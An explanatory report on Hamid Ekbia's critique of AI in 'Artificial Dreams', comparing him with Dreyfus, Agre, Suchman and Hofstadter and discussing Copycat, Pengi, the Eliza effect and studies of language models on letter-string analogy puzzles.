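# Hamid Ekbia among the critics of AI: Dreyfus, Agre, Suchman and Hofstadter

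## What is Ekbia's critique of AI, and how does he classify its critics?

Hamid Ekbia is an Iranian-American scholar of artificial intelligence (AI), computing and their place in society. According to Syracuse University Today's *Hamid Ekbia, PhD, Appointed Director of Autonomous Systems Policy Institute* (2022), he holds degrees in electrical engineering from the Abadan Institute of Technology in Iran and the University of California, Los Angeles, and a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science from Indiana University. His doctoral adviser at Indiana was Douglas Hofstadter. His 2003 dissertation was titled "AI dreams and discourse: Science and engineering in tension", according to *Hamid R. Ekbia, Ph.D*, an entry in Neurotree, a database of academic lineages. The second half of that title is also a heading in the prologue of his book *Artificial Dreams* (2008).

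The book critiques AI from the standpoint of cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind. Ekbia wanted to know what people had learned about human thinking from AI's successes and failures. In the preface he describes himself as fascinated by the field's achievements and frustrated by its false promises. He wrote just after the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, where the field got its name, and he thought a revival of interest in AI made a critical reassessment necessary.

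This report compares Ekbia with four other critics of AI. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued from the 1960s on that human intelligence depends on skills for getting around in the world rather than on an isolated mind manipulating symbols. Philip Agre earned a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and then examined the assumptions behind the field's methods. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, holds that people act by responding to circumstances, using plans as a resource rather than as a controlling program. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has a research group that writes small programs that make analogies.

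### Three practices and the gap between them

Ekbia divides AI research into three practices, which he thinks researchers pursue at the same time. In engineering, they build precise working systems. In science, they use these systems as models to explain the human mind and behaviour. In discourse, they describe what the systems do in psychological terms, such as "learns" or "understands". Ekbia traces this scheme to Alan Turing's design of universal machines.

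Many in the field saw the combination of science and engineering as a strength. Herbert Simon, one of AI's pioneers, argued in 1995 that nobody needed to decide which of the two AI was, because it was both. The combination appealed to people because it offered a way to understand thinking by building it. A theory of thinking that runs on a computer seems more real than one that exists only on paper, and it fails visibly when it is wrong. Ekbia notes that even Dreyfus credited AI with a certain honesty for this reason.

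AI runs into trouble because engineering and science have different standards of success. An engineer succeeds when the system performs to specification. A scientist who wants to explain human behaviour has a harder job, because people not only function physically but also follow rules, pursue goals and care about truth and beauty. A system can therefore succeed as engineering and explain very little about people. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, largely through brute-force search, it showed that engineers could build such a machine, but what the victory implied about human thought was a separate question. In the chapter *Deep Blue*, Ekbia treats the match as a scientific experiment that shows how metaphors and cultural and material conditions influence what scientists conclude.

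In Ekbia's account, researchers use psychological language to bridge this gap. The habit is older than AI. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, admitted in 1838 that he described his machinery in terms borrowed from the mind because he found them "at once convenient and expressive". Researchers also describe people in the vocabulary of machines. Citing Agre, Ekbia complains that researchers pay too little attention to how vague the borrowed terms are. He does not object to analogy itself, and he allows, citing Hofstadter, that it may be the core of human cognition.

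He then makes the stronger claim that psychological language widens the gap it was supposed to close. The robot Cog is an example of how this could happen. Cog had a humanoid upper body, and its designers called it embodied, embedded, developing and integrated. In the chapter *Cog*, Ekbia repeats these words with deflating glosses. The robot has a body "or some fraction thereof". It is socialised, but only in a very minor way. As for development, there is a separate "baby" version named Kismet. Each term suggests a rich human capacity, but the designers built only a small piece of one. Anyone who takes the terms in their full sense will credit the robot with more than it has, and the designers must then explain something much bigger than what they made. Readers tend to do this, which is known as the Eliza effect, and Ekbia coins two terms of his own for it.

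The mixture of disciplines in AI makes matters worse, because computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers understand "symbol", "representation" and even "intelligence" differently. As a result, according to Ekbia, researchers talk past each other and reinvent existing ideas, and rival projects work on the same topics without learning from one another.

Examples of researchers describing programs in human terms are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that this loose language drives the whole field off course. Ekbia also blames intellectual, institutional, cultural and socio-economic pressures. Including these makes his explanation more believable but harder to test, since almost any episode in AI's history will fit at least one of them.

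### Why AI's revolutions fade

Ekbia thinks the tension among the three practices helps explain why, every so often in AI's history, a group of researchers announces that a new approach will overthrow the old ones. These groups tend to claim that intelligence is nothing but X, that it has nothing to do with Y, or both. The prologue has a table of eight such approaches, three of which show the pattern well.

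| Approach | Intelligence is "nothing but" | Intelligence "has nothing to do with" |
|---|---|---|
| Physical symbol system | Token manipulation | Body and environment |
| Connectionist | Neuron-like computation | Symbols and rules |
| Neo-robotic | Physical interaction | Representation |

AI began with the physical symbol system approach, in which thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Connectionists replaced the symbols with networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. The builders of robots such as Cog returned to the body, which the founders had left out, and some of them rejected internal representation altogether. Much of what one camp dismisses is what another considers essential.

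Ekbia argues that none of these dichotomies holds up in practice. The revolution shrinks to a limited reform, which mainstream AI absorbs, and old assumptions return under new labels. He compares the process to European anarchism around 1900, whose followers tried to abolish power through shocks such as assassination, changed little, and mostly ended up in the traditional political parties and camps. The comparison conveys how a radical break can end in a return to old ways, but it is loose, since historians usually class the killers of the Habsburg heir, whom Ekbia mentions, as nationalists rather than anarchists.

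Ekbia also questions how new these approaches are. In the chapter *Language Learning*, he traces connectionism from David Hume's view that mental activity consists mainly of associations among ideas through theories of neural circuitry from the 1940s and 1950s. On his account, the connectionist revival that came with *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986 was the return of a very old idea.

Connectionism is also the difficult case for Ekbia. He predicted that new approaches to AI would gradually merge into the existing ones, but since 2008 neural networks have taken over most of the field, so the prediction looks weaker now than when he made it. He could fairly reply that they succeeded as engineering. He also claims that mainstream AI has moved enormously far from its original aim of understanding human cognition, and the success of neural networks does not by itself count against that.

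### How Ekbia judges a project

If every approach overreaches, a critic needs some way to tell good work from bad. Failure alone is not enough, because bugs and glitches are a normal part of technical work. Ekbia cites an old Persian adage that nobody gets into the water without wet feet. He looks at whether researchers examine the assumptions that produced a problem or patch it and move on, whether they start from small, well-understood domains or leap from a raw intuition to a complicated system, and whether they keep to their stated principles as the project grows or drop them when they become inconvenient.

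Ekbia therefore judges a project's importance less by its size or sophistication than by whether three things agree: what the system does, what it signifies, and what its makers claim about both. "Signifies" presumably refers to what the system's performance shows about the mind. So a system built with trivial ambitions may be more promising than a grand project whose makers' claims do not match what they built.

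Cyc, which Doug Lenat and colleagues launched in 1984 to give a computer a vast store of knowledge, is the sort of grand project Ekbia has in mind. His chapter *Cyc* sets out the original plan. For the first ten years people would enter facts by hand, about a million of them by early estimates, using two person-centuries of labour and $50 million. By the late 1990s the machine would read and absorb databases by itself. Soon afterwards, "say by 2001" in Lenat's words, it would go past the frontiers of human knowledge and make its own discoveries. Under Ekbia's measure, the question is how much a store of hand-entered facts shows about human knowledge, and whether that comes near to supporting talk of a machine that does its own research. The project's expense and ambition are not faults under this measure.

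At the other extreme is Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's group that solves letter puzzles. Told that *abc* changes to *abd*, and asked what *iijjkk* should change to, it offers a range of answers, among them *iijjll* and *iijjkl*. In the chapter *Copycat*, Ekbia reports the belief that the program has some creativity, "albeit a minute one". Both the program and the claim are small, which fits his description of modest but promising work, although he does not name Copycat when he states that measure in the prologue. Hofstadter was Ekbia's adviser, and of the nine approaches the book covers, his is the only one without a row in the table of disruptive claims. A sceptical reader will notice the omission, but it is not proof of bias, because Ekbia presents the table as a set of salient examples and not a full list.

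By the "dream" in his book's title, Ekbia means something that motivates inquiry, drives action and invites commitment, not a delusion. AI, as he sees it, inherits a very old human wish to create things in the human image and so to understand what people are. Most of the chapters pair a modern system with the thinker whose dream its builders inherited: Deep Blue with Thomas Hobbes, for whom reasoning was reckoning, Cyc with the logician George Boole, and Cog with Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who declared that man is a machine. Researchers have realised or could realise some of these dreams, while others, in Ekbia's view, exist only in the way people talk about AI. He wrote the book to tell the two apart. In a review for *Choice*, C. Tappert of Pace University called its taxonomy and history of the different views of AI a major contribution.

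### The map of critics

Ekbia classifies criticism of AI as philosophical, social or reflexive. He places the philosophers on a scale that runs from total embrace (Margaret Boden and Daniel Dennett) through qualified support (Andy Clark and John Haugeland, among others) to sharp criticism (Dreyfus and Hilary Putnam). John Searle is at the far end, having dismissed a major strand of AI by arguing that its systems manipulate signs that have no meaning for them. Since the scale includes supporters of AI, a "critique" in Ekbia's sense need not be hostile and is closer to the criticism of art or literature.

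Social critics, including Suchman, come from anthropology, sociology and related fields. Some anthropologists have described AI as a culture that projects its own values onto its systems. Ekbia thinks AI researchers mostly ignored these critics but did respond to the other group of outsiders, the philosophers, usually with incomprehension or outrage and occasionally with cautious reflection. He believes that responding to the philosophers made the field more vigorous and self-aware.

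Ekbia says he is writing reflexive criticism. In the *Epilogue*, he explains this as an evaluation of a field's background assumptions, biases and principles, and of how they guide the making of theories, models and technical systems. Scientists seldom do this to their own field. They review one another's papers and try to replicate experiments, but leave the deeper questioning to philosophers, sociologists or even religious and political ideologues. Ekbia suggests that peer review presumably makes self-criticism seem less necessary. He wants to break with that tradition to contribute to AI rather than refute it.

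Ekbia also sorts critics by whether they write from within AI or from outside it. The insiders he lists are Hofstadter, Agre, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who wrote as a pair, and Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing who was another of Ekbia's mentors. The outsiders he lists are Dreyfus, Suchman, the sociologists Harry Collins and Steve Woolgar, the historian Paul Edwards and the anthropologist Diana Forsythe. He names both groups, which do not include Searle, as earlier critics who shared his constructive aim.

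Ekbia's two classifications use different criteria, so a critic can fit both. "Philosophical" and "social" describe a critic's discipline, while "reflexive" describes a critic's relation to the field. Smith could count as philosophical because of his subject and reflexive because of his position. Hofstadter and Agre also look like reflexive critics, since they examined AI while working in it, though this is an inference from where Ekbia places them. Ekbia's own case is less simple. He studied AI under Hofstadter, then moved into the philosophy of science and science studies, the disciplines of many of the people on his list of outsiders. He found science studies useful but too distant from the formal and technical questions central to AI. To cover both sides, he adopted an approach that he credits to Agre and calls technical-critical practice.

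## What did Ekbia take from Hofstadter, and where does he go further?

Hofstadter influenced Ekbia before they met. In the 1980s a friend gave Ekbia a copy of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter's book about minds, machines and self-reference. Ekbia recalls in the preface to *Artificial Dreams* that he was desperately looking for exciting ideas to lift him out of the distress of the time. There he puts Hofstadter first among the people who influenced the book. He credits him with planting the original dream, which was to build bridges between science, technology and the humanities, and with cultivating his scepticism toward unfounded claims and insisting on simple, accessible prose. Ekbia dedicated the book to "Doug" and to his own wife, Mahin.

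Hofstadter builds computer models of thinking and distrusts inflated claims about such models, but he never ruled out machine thought. In a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had seen no reason in principle why computers could not rival human intelligence, though he had expected it to take hundreds of years. His scepticism is much milder than Searle's. Ekbia opens his chapter on Hofstadter's work with a passage in which Hofstadter calls himself a romantic about human creativity and adds that nobody in AI should expect full success overnight, "nor should anyone want it".

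### How Copycat solves a puzzle

Hofstadter developed the program Copycat with his student Melanie Mitchell. Ekbia's chapter includes a puzzle that looks trivial: if *abc* becomes *abd*, what should *iijjkk* become? Ekbia lists nine answers that Copycat gives, each of which fits a different reading of the strings.

| Answer | A rule that produces it | What the solver has to notice |
|---|---|---|
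| *iijjll* | Replace the last group with its successor | The pairs, and the alphabetical order of the pairs |
| *iijjkl* | Replace the last letter with its successor | Alphabetical order, but not the pairs |
| *iijjdd* | Replace the last group with *d*s | The pairs, but not that *d* follows *c* |
| *iijjkk* | Replace *c* with *d* | Only which letters are present |

People usually prefer *iijjll*, which treats each doubled letter as a unit, so that *kk* has the same role in the second string as *c* has in the first. The answer *iijjkl* replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet but breaks up a pair. Leaving *iijjkk* unchanged is logical, since the string has no *c* to replace, but it treats the change as specific to the letter *c*, so nothing carries over to the new string. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language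 Models* that letter-string puzzles have no single correct answer, though people generally agree on one.

Copycat interprets letter strings without trying every possible reading in turn. *ARCANA* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark for analogical reasoning, lists Copycat's main parts as a Slipnet, a workspace and a population of perceptual agents. The Slipnet is a network of related concepts, such as "successor", "last" and "group". The workspace holds the strings and any structure the program has built on them so far. The agents are small pieces of code that each do one job, such as linking two neighbouring letters or proposing that two *k*s form a group.

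The program chooses agents partly at random, so different runs can end in different answers. When an agent builds a group, the concept "group" becomes more active in the Slipnet, which makes the program more likely to run other agents that look for groups. A number called the temperature tracks how well the structures fit together. The program chooses more randomly while the temperature is high, and settles on the reading it has built as the temperature falls.

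A related concept can also replace an active one, which Hofstadter's group calls slippage. In *iijjll*, "letter" slips to "group". *ARCANA* gives a harder case, in which *abc* becomes *abd* and the task is to change *xyz* in the same way. The letter *z* has no successor, and dropping it to leave *xy* satisfies nobody. A better answer is *wyz*, which takes two slippages at once, from "last" to "first" and from "successor" to "predecessor".

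Copycat's domain is so small that a reader can list everything in it, which makes it easy to apply Ekbia's measure and check the project's claims against what the program does. When Copycat processes the letter *k*, it has the actual letter, not a crude stand-in for something richer. Exaggeration is still possible when generalizing beyond letter puzzles. Hofstadter believes that models of analogy-making can give insight into art, science, language and music, but solving letter puzzles does not establish this.

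### From the Eliza effect to the attribution fallacy

The Eliza effect takes its name from a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Bender (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that ELIZA applied simple rules to what the user typed. It swapped "I" and "you" and added stock phrases, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" The word "everybody" could trigger a question about who in particular the user meant. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, a role that let it keep a conversation going with almost no knowledge of the world.

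Hofstadter warned against the effect in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995), a book about his group's programs. Ekbia lists Hofstadter's work of that year among the critiques that inspired his own, so he probably took the concept from there.

Hofstadter's account of the Eliza effect was mainly concerned with words. Ekbia extends the idea to AI artifacts of every kind, and uses the term "Generalized Eliza Effect" for their often exaggerated power to delude a casual observer. His examples include a program's account of a visit to the zoo, a computer-generated painting, a Chopin-style mazurka and the kind of "eyeball-to-eyeball encounter" a person has with a robot that has a face.

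The counterpart is the attribution fallacy, in which people uncritically accept the suggestion that a program is dealing with a real-world situation. Ekbia imagines a program that supposedly explains why a shuttle launch failed. Readers assume the program represents the launch roughly as they picture it, when it may have only a few variables with vivid names. They then slip back and forth between the real event and the model until they lose track of how little the model contains. Ekbia complains that hardly any researchers warn in print that the entities in their models are simpler than they look.

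The two new terms overlap a good deal, and a reader could manage with the old one. Ekbia's larger addition is his explanation of why the illusion lasts. He mostly blames researchers who do nothing to stop it. He says they stay silent because they have invested heavily in their projects, because they are human and partly fall for the illusion themselves, and because they work under the opposing pressures of science and engineering. On this account, individual users' misreading results from how researchers talk and what their field rewards. Ekbia also looks at who pays for the work. His epilogue has a table of the funding that the roboticist Hans Moravec received for military-related projects.

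Ekbia sometimes chose old or minor systems because weak programs show most clearly how easily people are impressed. This is a sensible way to study gullibility, but it cannot show that people are wrong to be impressed by a strong program.

### Copycat by Ekbia's own standard

Ekbia says he does not want to promote some approaches to AI while debunking others. His treatment of Copycat is a fair test of that, since his teacher, Hofstadter, designed it, and the evidence is mixed. In his favor, he makes only a modest claim for the program's creativity and prints its poor answers, including plain *abd*, beside the good ones.

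Ekbia is less careful in his captions. In the same chapter, he puts quotation marks around "meaningful" when he describes the objects in pictures by Aaron, a program that draws and paints. Yet he writes in a caption, with no such marks, that Copycat "evaluates its satisfaction" by using temperature, a number that the program computes from the structures in its workspace. "Satisfaction" is the sort of borrowed psychological word that he objects to elsewhere. He also writes that Copycat "is believed to have" some creativity, without saying who believes it. A caption and a vague phrase are weak evidence of favouritism, but they show that even a critic of this language finds it hard to avoid.

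### Hofstadter changes his mind

The mazurka on Ekbia's list probably came from Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program by the composer David Cope that recombined patterns from a composer's works into new pieces in the same style. The program had shaken Hofstadter, who had argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program would have to live in the world and have feelings before it could write music like Chopin's or Bach's. Cope's program did neither, yet Hofstadter found its mazurka new, Chopin-like and far from empty. When he played the program's music to audiences of musicians, many mistook it for music by the composer it imitated. In 2014 he told about twenty Google engineers that he was "terrified". He feared that the human qualities he most admired would turn out to be easy to mechanise.

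Ekbia thinks people who hear this kind of music overestimate the program that composed it, but his teacher Hofstadter had to consider that he had overestimated how much of a mind it takes to write a moving piece.

By 2023 he had largely accepted this. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes an interview in which he described the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic and said that machines might soon be far more intelligent than people. He was unsure how soon, since part of him thought five years and part of him twenty. He was most surprised that language models are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction. He would never have expected such a network to produce deep thinking, and he wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had supposed.

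Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, himself included, had concluded that the secret of intelligence would involve "strange loops", Hofstadter's term for a kind of self-reference from which he thinks the self arises. Today's models outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, and nobody had to build self-reference into them. Their ability to talk about themselves was a by-product of training on text about everything else. Aaronson allows that a strange loop might emerge inside a model without anyone designing it, but he doubts that anyone who had not grown up with the book would find this a useful way to think about language models.

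Two years later, Hofstadter told the science writer John Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that all of today's AI still frightened him and that humanity was "playing with fire". In the 1990s he had written an essay asking who "we" would be in 2493. He later changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to change it to 2033.

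Hofstadter still uses the idea of the Eliza effect, however. At about the same time, he wrote to a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious. Gary Marcus reprinted the letter in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails, full of excited talk about recursion, and the language model output people sent him read like rehashed science fiction about conscious robots. He warned the reader of "the power of the Eliza effect on intelligent humans". This is hard to reconcile with his remark in 2023 that something in systems like GPT-4 seemed to merit the word "I". But the letter is about consciousness, and his fear is mostly about ability. A person can think that a machine will outdo people at most tasks and still find its talk about its inner life empty.

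### Language models and letter puzzles

Researchers have since used Copycat's puzzles to test systems that were not built to solve them. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave the puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the model beat the students' average on most types of problem. Critics suspected that it had succeeded because its training data contained similar puzzles.

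Lewis and Mitchell tested that suspicion by changing the alphabet. They shuffled between two and twenty of its letters, or replaced letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle. Someone who understands "successor" should be able to apply it to any order. They gave 263 people 14 problems each and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same kinds of problem. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell sharply when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols. Everyone did badly on the hardest puzzles, with 26% for people and 20% for GPT-4, so the difference is mainly on easy problems.

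The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, had already offered another explanation for results of this kind in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting, which language models did badly. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to find the positions of letters, it did about as well as people on 120 problems. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Of the mistakes made by the version with code, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in an earlier study.

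Their explanation, that the models have trouble counting, is plausible but incomplete. Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models to name the next or previous letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, and the models generally could. Results for other models were also uneven. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B fell as the alphabet departed further from the usual one. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3 matched people on a different task, applying relations between words to strings of symbols, but two other models did not.

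More recently, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) looked inside the models. Researchers gave small open models 500 prompts for each of two rules. One rule moves the last letter forward, as in *abc* to *abd*, and the other moves the first letter back, as in *bcd* to *acd*. An answer counted only if all three letters were right. After two worked examples, the models had largely mastered the first rule. On the second, a model from Google's Gemma family always got the unchanged last letter right but the changed first letter only 23.6% of the time, so it could copy but had trouble applying the rule. The researchers also swapped internal activity between prompts and measured how the predicted letters shifted, to find the parts of the network that carry the rule.

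None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026. The comparisons with people used systems now several generations old, and the newest study used small ones, so low scores in these experiments don't show what the best systems can do. Mitchell, who helped create the best-known program for solving these puzzles, said on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* in August 2026 that she never would have dreamed AI could get this far just by training on huge amounts of human-generated data.

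### When crediting a machine is no longer a fallacy

Ekbia's fallacy is accepting a suggestion uncritically, so someone who credits a machine with an ability after a proper test does not commit it. The claim should be narrow, and the test should include cases where a shortcut would fail. Tests supported the claim that GPT-3 solved ordinary letter puzzles about as well as students, but not the claim that it could reason by analogy in general, because its accuracy dropped when the alphabet changed. The results for GPT-4 with code support a claim between these two, since it handled unfamiliar alphabets with a tool for finding positions.

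Bender would set a stricter standard. She argues that claims about a system's capabilities are unsupported without a theory of how it produces its results. Otherwise, testers may be reading reasoning into output that only reproduces the distribution of words in text. This is too strict for claims about ability. People judged one another's skill at chess or arithmetic by setting new problems long before anyone had a theory of how the brain does either. Research on models' internal circuits is also beginning to supply the kind of theory she asks for.

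Her demand is much more reasonable when the claim is that a machine thinks as people do, because matching scores are not enough to show that. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes also comparing reaction times and patterns of error as problems become more complex. Holyoak (2025), in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, reports that what made analogies hard for people also made them hard for ChatGPT, which is some evidence that the two solve them in similar ways. But he warns that a model without human limits on memory and attention may solve analogies by mechanisms that people do not have.

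In terms of Ekbia's three practices, a language model can succeed as engineering without succeeding as science. Copycat is stronger as science than as engineering, because its makers designed its process as a theory of how people see structure in a string of letters, and it can do almost nothing else.

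## Does Ekbia criticise AI from inside, as Agre did?

Ekbia credits his approach, technical-critical practice, to Philip Agre, who was an AI insider. Agre did his doctoral research at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote programs there and spent several years trying to reform the field before he left it for social science. Agre (1997) describes that attempt in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* and explains why it was so difficult.

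### How Agre learned to doubt AI

Agre came to MIT knowing little beyond mathematics and computers. He struggled to find an original thesis topic because every subject he tried seemed to lead to a few technical solutions that somebody had already published. When he worked on how a machine might learn concepts, for example, he kept arriving at the same mathematical structure for ordering the possible definitions of a concept.

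Agre could not get help from other fields either, because he was unable to read their serious literature. His training was a bigger obstacle than the vocabulary. It had taught him to read every text as the description of a mechanism, and philosophy makes little sense when read that way.

Agre got out of this partly by keeping a notebook. For a couple of years he recorded episodes from his daily life, such as washing the dishes or taking out the rubbish, and named the small troubles that kept recurring. He came to believe that AI had started in the wrong place, because its researchers pictured a mind solving problems internally, while most of what he recorded was routine dealing with familiar surroundings.

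To find words for this, Agre sought out AI's critics, among them Hubert Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman, who got him reading the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. He made progress only when he stopped translating these writers' ideas into mechanisms and learned their languages on their own terms. He also drew on Michel Foucault's suggestion that when two schools of thought conflict, one can ask whether both belong to a single way of thinking, and how it arose, instead of choosing between them.

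### How AI researchers absorb objections

When Agre took his new ideas back to his colleagues, they could hardly recognise them as objections. He attributes this to the double meaning of AI's technical terms, and his main example is "planning".

In AI programs, a plan is usually a data structure much like a computer program, a series of steps that the machine assembles and then carries out. But researchers also apply the word to any orderly, purposeful behaviour. Agre traces the ambiguity to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by three psychologists who defined a plan very broadly but mostly used the word for something much narrower.

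A critic who denies that people live by plans is denying the narrow claim, but AI researchers hear a denial of the broad one, as if the critic thought human behaviour had no order at all. They ask for a working program that does better. If the critic writes one, they reply that it too can be said to have plans, so it is nothing new. Asking for a working alternative obliges critics to express their disagreement in the language they disagree with, which makes the request less fair than it sounds.

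Researchers also move between science and engineering. They make claims about knowledge or learning, and when someone objects that human knowledge is not like that, they reply that they meant knowledge in general, then go back to comparing their systems with people. Agre thinks they apply engineering standards to words whose meaning comes from human life, though he does not accuse them of dishonesty. The vagueness helps researchers carry a technique from story-telling to medical diagnosis, but it also makes other ways of working very hard for them to imagine.

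Agre's remedy was critical technical practice, in which the people who build systems also examine the assumptions behind their methods, as part of the same work. In the preface to *Computation and Human Experience*, he calls the book "actually a work of AI". He believed that mistaken ideas about human nature cause recurring technical trouble, so a builder can treat a persistent difficulty as a clue to such an idea.

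The essay turns this into a procedure. The critic works out what trouble a mistaken idea should cause and checks whether it occurs. If it does, researchers should rethink the idea and continue, without concluding that AI as a whole is refuted. If it does not, the critic should ask whether vague language, notation or the design of the experiments is hiding it. Trouble can stay hidden, but this last step is risky because a critic who can always keep looking never has to admit that the prediction was wrong.

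### Pengi, a program that plays without a plan

Agre's best-known attempt at an alternative was Pengi, which his fellow student David Chapman mostly wrote. Agre and Chapman (1987) presented it in *Pengi* as a program that could act in complex and apparently planned ways without an explicit model of the world. It played Pengo, a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin and the bees can both kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block kills any bee it hits.

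Spector's course notes, *Situated Activity*, contrast Pengi with a conventional planner. A planner would work out the direction away from the nearest bee, send the penguin that way until it reached a wall, and then have it kick through. Pengi has separate rules, such as running away when chased and kicking through a wall after running into one. It repeats these actions because the bees keep coming and the walls keep getting in the way, without any instruction to repeat them.

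Pengi represents objects by their role in what the player is doing, using descriptions such as *the-block-I'm-pushing*. A conventional program might instead name a block *block-213*, store its coordinates and record that it is next to *bee-23*. Agre called Pengi's approach deictic representation, after words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on the speaker's situation. Different blocks can fill the same role at different times, and Pengi responds to all of them alike, so it does not need to work out which of many named blocks a rule applies to.

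A few years later Agre concluded that Pengi had kept more of the old approach than he and Chapman had hoped. The program had an overhead view of the whole maze and no body located in it, so any part of the screen could matter at any moment. It could keep track of an object only by following it across the screen. Agre compared this to his earlier program that kept track of toy blocks by their names. He still thought that both programs had introduced useful methods, but neither broke with the old approach as completely as he had wanted.

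Others doubted that Pengi was a break at all. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, classed Pengi as an ordinary symbol system, the kind of program it was meant to challenge. Chapman and Agre had argued that their representations were not symbols in the traditional sense, since *the-bee-I'm-chasing* could refer to any bee. Vera and Simon answered that by this logic the words "this" and "she" would not be symbols either. They also described a symbolic program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg. The program chose each move by looking at the disks, kept no stored list of goals, and could carry on after someone disturbed the puzzle.

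This looks like the absorption that Agre describes, although his essay does not mention Vera and Simon's article. They count as a symbol any pattern that a system can compare with others and use to stand for something, and it is hard to think of a working program that would fail that test. But their case does not rest only on a convenient definition. The point about pronouns is a good one, and their Tower of Hanoi program shows that a system can react to the situation at hand without giving up symbols. Agre granted that Pengi was, technically, an incremental advance. The field also came to call work in this style "reactive planning", which turned a criticism of planning into a kind of planning.

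### Can anyone program Heidegger?

Dreyfus, by contrast, criticised Pengi for not being radical enough. Heidegger distinguished contemplating an object and its properties from being absorbed in using it. A carpenter at work responds to what the job calls for, without attending to the hammer as a thing that has the function of hammering. Agre meant deictic representation as a rough computational counterpart of this absorbed use. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) credits Agre with having in one way understood Heidegger's point better than Dreyfus himself did at the time.

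Dreyfus still calls the approach a "dead end". In Pengi, a rule fixes the response whenever an ice block in a certain role comes close. The program acquires no skill and learns nothing. Because its designers decided beforehand what could be relevant, it avoids the frame problem, the problem of how a system can tell which facts matter, and which still hold, when something changes. Dreyfus argues that people can tell because their bodies, needs and culture make things significant to them. A program would need a detailed model of a body and motivations like ours, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building one.

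Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, admires Agre but states the objection more absolutely. Following Heidegger, he holds that human existence is open, meaning that people partly make themselves what they are by living and so have no fixed nature that a programmer could write down. If someone did program this openness, he argues, it would not be what Heidegger meant. No program could count against this argument, so it gives no information about what machines will be able to do.

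Dreyfus took a greater risk of being proved wrong by tying his objection to what programs can do. Programs that learn are now common, and language models handle many changes of context without anyone listing the relevant facts in advance. They do this without a model of a human body, which counts against his view of what intelligent behaviour requires. It does not settle whether anything is significant *for* them, in his sense.

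Agre's wider proposal does not depend on Pengi. When Masís reposted his article in December 2025, he wrote in the abstract that Agre's lasting contribution lay less in a workable Heideggerian AI than in pushing technical researchers to be reflexive, aware of their history and openly philosophical. Masís thus keeps critical technical practice as a demand on researchers but gives up on the program. His abstract shows continuing interest among philosophers, but not that AI laboratories work this way.

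### What Ekbia took from Agre, and what he changed

Ekbia cites Agre for the complaint about vague psychological terms, but he probably took more from him than that. Agre had already described AI as a discursive practice and shown how its researchers shift between science and engineering. Ekbia's scheme likewise treats AI as three practices: scientific, engineering and discursive. He credits the scheme to Alan Turing, so Agre's influence on it is an inference, but Ekbia had read both of Agre's 1997 works. Agre also proposed judging a project by how rigorously its researchers struggle with the difficulties in its design, whether or not one shares their beliefs about people. Ekbia's test of how researchers deal with problems is very similar.

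The two differ over blame. Agre worried that he would seem to condemn AI researchers as conspirators or fools, and looked for causes in habits and language that people are mostly unaware of. Ekbia also describes pressures on researchers, but still holds the researchers mainly responsible for the Eliza effect. Agre's account is more generous and probably easier for a researcher to accept. Ekbia's is more practical in one respect, since an author can warn readers how simple a model is without first reforming the language of a whole field.

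Agre and Ekbia also explain absorption differently. Agre explains how researchers make a new idea look old by describing it in their usual terms. In Ekbia's account of failed revolutions, the new approach really does come to resemble the old ones, as its supporters fall back on assumptions they had rejected. Agre had noticed this too, and wrote in his preface that would-be revolutionaries in AI are "continually reinventing the wheel". But he warned that AI researchers who call something nothing new are partly right and partly wrong, and that it takes great effort to tell which part is which.

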